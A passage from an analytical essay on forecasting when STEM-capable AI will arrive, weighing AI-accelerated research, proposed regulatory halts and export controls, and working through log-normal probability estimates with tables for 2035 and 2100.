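This kind of wait slows the feedback but doesn't affect the rest of research. Suppose AI has doubled the pace of research, so that its contribution equals everyone else's, and that this contribution doubles every year. If researchers had to use models three months behind the best, AI's contribution would be 16% smaller, and research would move at 1.84 times its pace without AI instead of twice. If the contribution doubled every five months, the same wait would reduce the pace to 1.66 times. A three-month wait therefore weakens fast feedback more than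 slow feedback, but it doesn't come close to stopping either.

The power to block a training run could cause a much longer delay. Amodei would let regulators stop companies from training or deploying models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, though he doesn't say where the thresholds should be. OpenAI proposes a similar rule, with whether people can still monitor the model as the test for passing the first threshold, and notes that monitoring has become harder as models have improved. Such a rule has no time limit, so the delay could last for many years if nobody found a way to monitor the next generation of models.

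OpenAI also wants limits on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits might not affect when STEM-capable AI arrives, because a system that only matches capable scientists could stay below them.

#### Whether governments will act

White House adviser David Sacks called Amodei's plan regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft leaders call for limits* (2026). But The Business Times reports that large Democratic gains in the midterm elections and growing public concern have made a safety law more likely. Congress is also negotiating three bills to tighten export controls on AI chips. These would mainly slow developers outside the United States, so they would do little to delay the first STEM-capable system if an American company builds it. They could still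 delay it indirectly, because American companies would find it easier to slow down if they had a bigger lead over China.

Mowshowitz supports the three bills, but in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* he doubts that the proposed risk reports would be hard to game. He also says that companies have not given outside evaluators all the access they promised. If he is right, a law could pass and still barely delay AI.

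Most of these proposals would delay AI by months, or by a year or two, and none is a permanent ban. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* describes a longer delay, in which the American and Chinese governments act together and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. The project presents this as a recommendation, not a prediction. Even a ten-year delay should lower the estimate for 2100 much less than a permanent ban would.

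### A worked example

The inputs below are chosen to illustrate the calculation. Suppose a forecaster estimates how much more progress STEM-capable AI needs, measured in years at the pace of 2024 and 2025. Her median is 15 years. Her uncertainty is log-normal, which means that the natural logarithm of the number of years follows a bell curve. The standard deviation of that logarithm is 0.9, which gives about a two-thirds chance that the true number is between 6 and 37 years. She also gives a 10% chance that AI never becomes STEM-capable, whatever the pace.

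If research runs at *s* times the old pace for *t* years, it delivers *st* years of old-pace progress. The chance that this is enough is

P = 0.9 × Φ(ln(*st*/15)/0.9),

where Φ(*z*) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below *z*. The first 0.9 is the 90% chance that the threshold is reachable, and the second is the spread. They are equal only by coincidence.

For the end of 2035, counting from the start of 2027, *t* is 9. With no speed-up, the calculation goes as follows:

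1. Nine years is 0.6 of the median, and the natural logarithm of 0.6 is −0.51.
2. Dividing by the spread gives −0.57.
3. About 28.5% of a bell curve lies below −0.57.
4. Multiplying by 0.9 gives about 26%.

At twice the old pace, the nine years bring 18 years' worth of progress. The logarithm of 18/15 is 0.18, and dividing it by the spread gives 0.20. About 58% of the curve lies below that, and 90% of 58% is 52%.

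| Pace compared with 2024–25 | By 2035 | By 2035, after a two-year halt | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same | 26% | 18% | 87% |
| 1.3 times | 35% | 26% | 88% |
| Twice | 52% | 42% | 90% |

A two-year halt would cancel a 1.3-fold speed-up over the nine years to the end of 2035, because the remaining seven years would produce 9.1 years of progress at the faster pace. Cancelling a doubling would take a halt of four and a half years.

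The halt in the table stops all progress, which no company has proposed. If researchers kept working on training methods while large training runs were paused, and chips kept getting cheaper, part of the lost progress would return when the runs resumed. The same column also covers a slowdown caused by slower growth in computing after 2030. If progress falls to 60% of its previous pace, the five years from 2031 to 2035 deliver three years' worth of progress, the same as with a two-year halt.

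Governments and companies are also more likely to halt AI development if AI is improving quickly. A forecaster who is unsure about feedback should therefore account for the chance of a halt when comparing 26% with 52%. If a doubled pace made a two-year halt certain, feedback would raise the estimate from 26% to 42% instead of 52%.

A two-year halt lowers the probability for 2100 by less than half a percentage point in every row. A ten-year halt starting in 2027 would rule out STEM-capable AI by 2035, but with no speed-up it would lower the figure for 2100 only from 87% to 85%. If the forecaster gave a 10% chance to a ban that began in 2027 and lasted past 2100, every figure in the table would fall by a tenth. The 87% for 2100 would become 78%, and the 26% for 2035 would become 23%.

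#### Varying the median

Doubling the pace of progress has the same effect on the estimates as halving the median time until such AI exists. For a forecaster who is unsure whether that median is 15 or 30 years, the answer matters as much as whether AI doubles the pace.

| Median progress still needed | By 2035, old pace | By 2035, 1.3 times | By 2035, twice | By 2035, twice, after a two-year halt | By 2100, old pace | By 2100, twice |
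|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 years | 67% | 74% | 83% | 79% | 90% | 90% |
| 15 years | 26% | 35% | 52% | 42% | 87% | 90% |
| 30 years | 8% | 13% | 26% | 18% | 76% | 87% |
| 60 years | 2% | 3% | 8% | 5% | 53% | 76% |

Doubling the pace of progress raises the 2035 estimate most when the median for the progress still needed is about 13 years. If AI needs much less than that, it will probably arrive by 2035 anyway, and if it needs much more, even a doubled pace will usually be too slow. The illustration's median of 15 years is close to that, so its rise from 26% to 52% is nearly the largest a doubling can produce with this spread. A narrower spread would make the rise larger, for example from 14% to 58% with a spread of 0.5.

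By 2100, the old pace would already deliver 74 years of progress. With a median of 15 years, that is nearly always enough if the threshold is reachable at all, so feedback can add only about three points before the estimate reaches its 90% ceiling. Raising the chance of "never" from 10% to 30% would matter far more, lowering the 2100 estimate to 67% at the old pace and 70% at twice that pace. Feedback matters a lot for 2100 only to someone who thinks the threshold is very distant, since with a median of 60 years, doubling the pace raises the estimate from 53% to 76%.

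This assumes that feedback doesn't change the chance that such AI is never built. AI systems doing research might lower that chance by finding a method that people would have missed. It would rise if a serious accident involving fast-improving AI led to a permanent ban, which is also possible. Both effects are speculative, but either could easily move the 2100 estimate more than the change in pace does.

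#### A pace that changes

The pace is unlikely to stay constant for nine years. Cotra points out that faster progress uses up easy ideas sooner, while the human workforce keeps growing at about its old rate, so AI's help has to keep growing to maintain the faster pace. In the growth equation, software efficiency can keep improving at twice its old rate only if research effort also grows at twice its old rate. If effort used to triple every year, as Cunningham and colleagues roughly assume, it now has to grow ninefold every year, with AI supplying the extra tripling. If AI's help stopped growing, progress would gradually slow towards its old pace.

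If the pace of progress doubles for three years and then returns to normal, the nine years to 2035 bring 12 years of progress at the old pace. The estimate for 2035 is then 36%, about the same as for a steady speed-up of 1.3. If the pace starts at 1.7 times the old one and rises 20% a year, the nine years bring about 35 years of progress and the estimate is 75%. The estimate therefore depends much more on the average pace up to 2035 than on the pace in October 2026. As thezvi notes, small changes in how fast progress accelerates can change the dates dramatically.

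#### Correcting a published forecast

The same method works on real forecasts. The log-normal curve through the dates from the Forecasting Research Institute's experts has a ceiling of 80%, a median 24 years after the start of 2027 and a spread of about 0.9. This curve gives 11% by 2035, which would rise to 30% at twice the pace.

That correction is right only if the experts ignored feedback, and they probably didn't. If they already assumed an average speed-up of 1.2 and the true figure is 1.7, the correction is a factor of about 1.4, and the estimate rises to 19%. The 1.2 is a guess, because nobody asked the experts what speed-up they assumed. A survey that asked for both the date and the assumed speed-up would let readers make this correction properly.

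### If the missing ability is hard to specify

These calculations apply one speed-up to everything AI still has to learn, although METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks.

In October, Anthropic said that Claude Mythos 5 had designed more efficient quantum circuits for eight kinds of computation, in some cases at least ten times better than published designs, according to Business Standard. The model proposed a circuit, an automated evaluator scored it, and the model tried again, with no human involved between rounds. This is real scientific and engineering work of a kind AI does well, but somebody had to turn it into a problem that a program could score. Much of science isn't already in that form, and deciding what to score is often the difficult part.

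The two main capabilities indices don't establish how fast AI is improving at science and engineering. Todd's best guess is that Anthropic's index contains more programming and more long tasks done by agents, while scores at the top of Epoch AI's index depend more on mathematics. He would watch Anthropic's index most closely for signs that AI is speeding up its own development, because programming matters more for AI research. That is reasonable for predicting when AI will automate AI research, but the emphasis on programming makes the index a less direct measure of progress towards automating the rest of science.

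Suppose the missing ability is judgement about which questions to pursue and when to abandon them, and feedback doesn't speed up progress on it. Judgement would then still take a median of 15 years, even with programming improving twice as fast. The estimate for 2035 would stay at 26%, or fall slightly if some other ability takes even longer.

A forecaster who gives equal odds to this case and to a doubling that covers everything should average 26% and 52% to get 39%. A speed-up of everything by a factor of about 1.4 would give the same estimate. She could reach a similar figure if she thought the doubling would last only a few years or applied mainly to Anthropic. Mother Jones reports that OpenAI found only a small increase in its own rate of progress, on a measure similar to the one that doubled at Anthropic.

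Equal odds may be too pessimistic about judgement, because good judgement in AI research is partly measurable. If an AI chooses which experiments to run, its developers can see within days whether the next model improves, and they can train the AI on the result. Whether that skill would carry over to chemistry or geology is uncertain. Repeating the study by Kirgis and colleagues with the models Anthropic trained in autumn 2026, and adding some questions from laboratory sciences, would give better evidence on this than another year of rising index scores.
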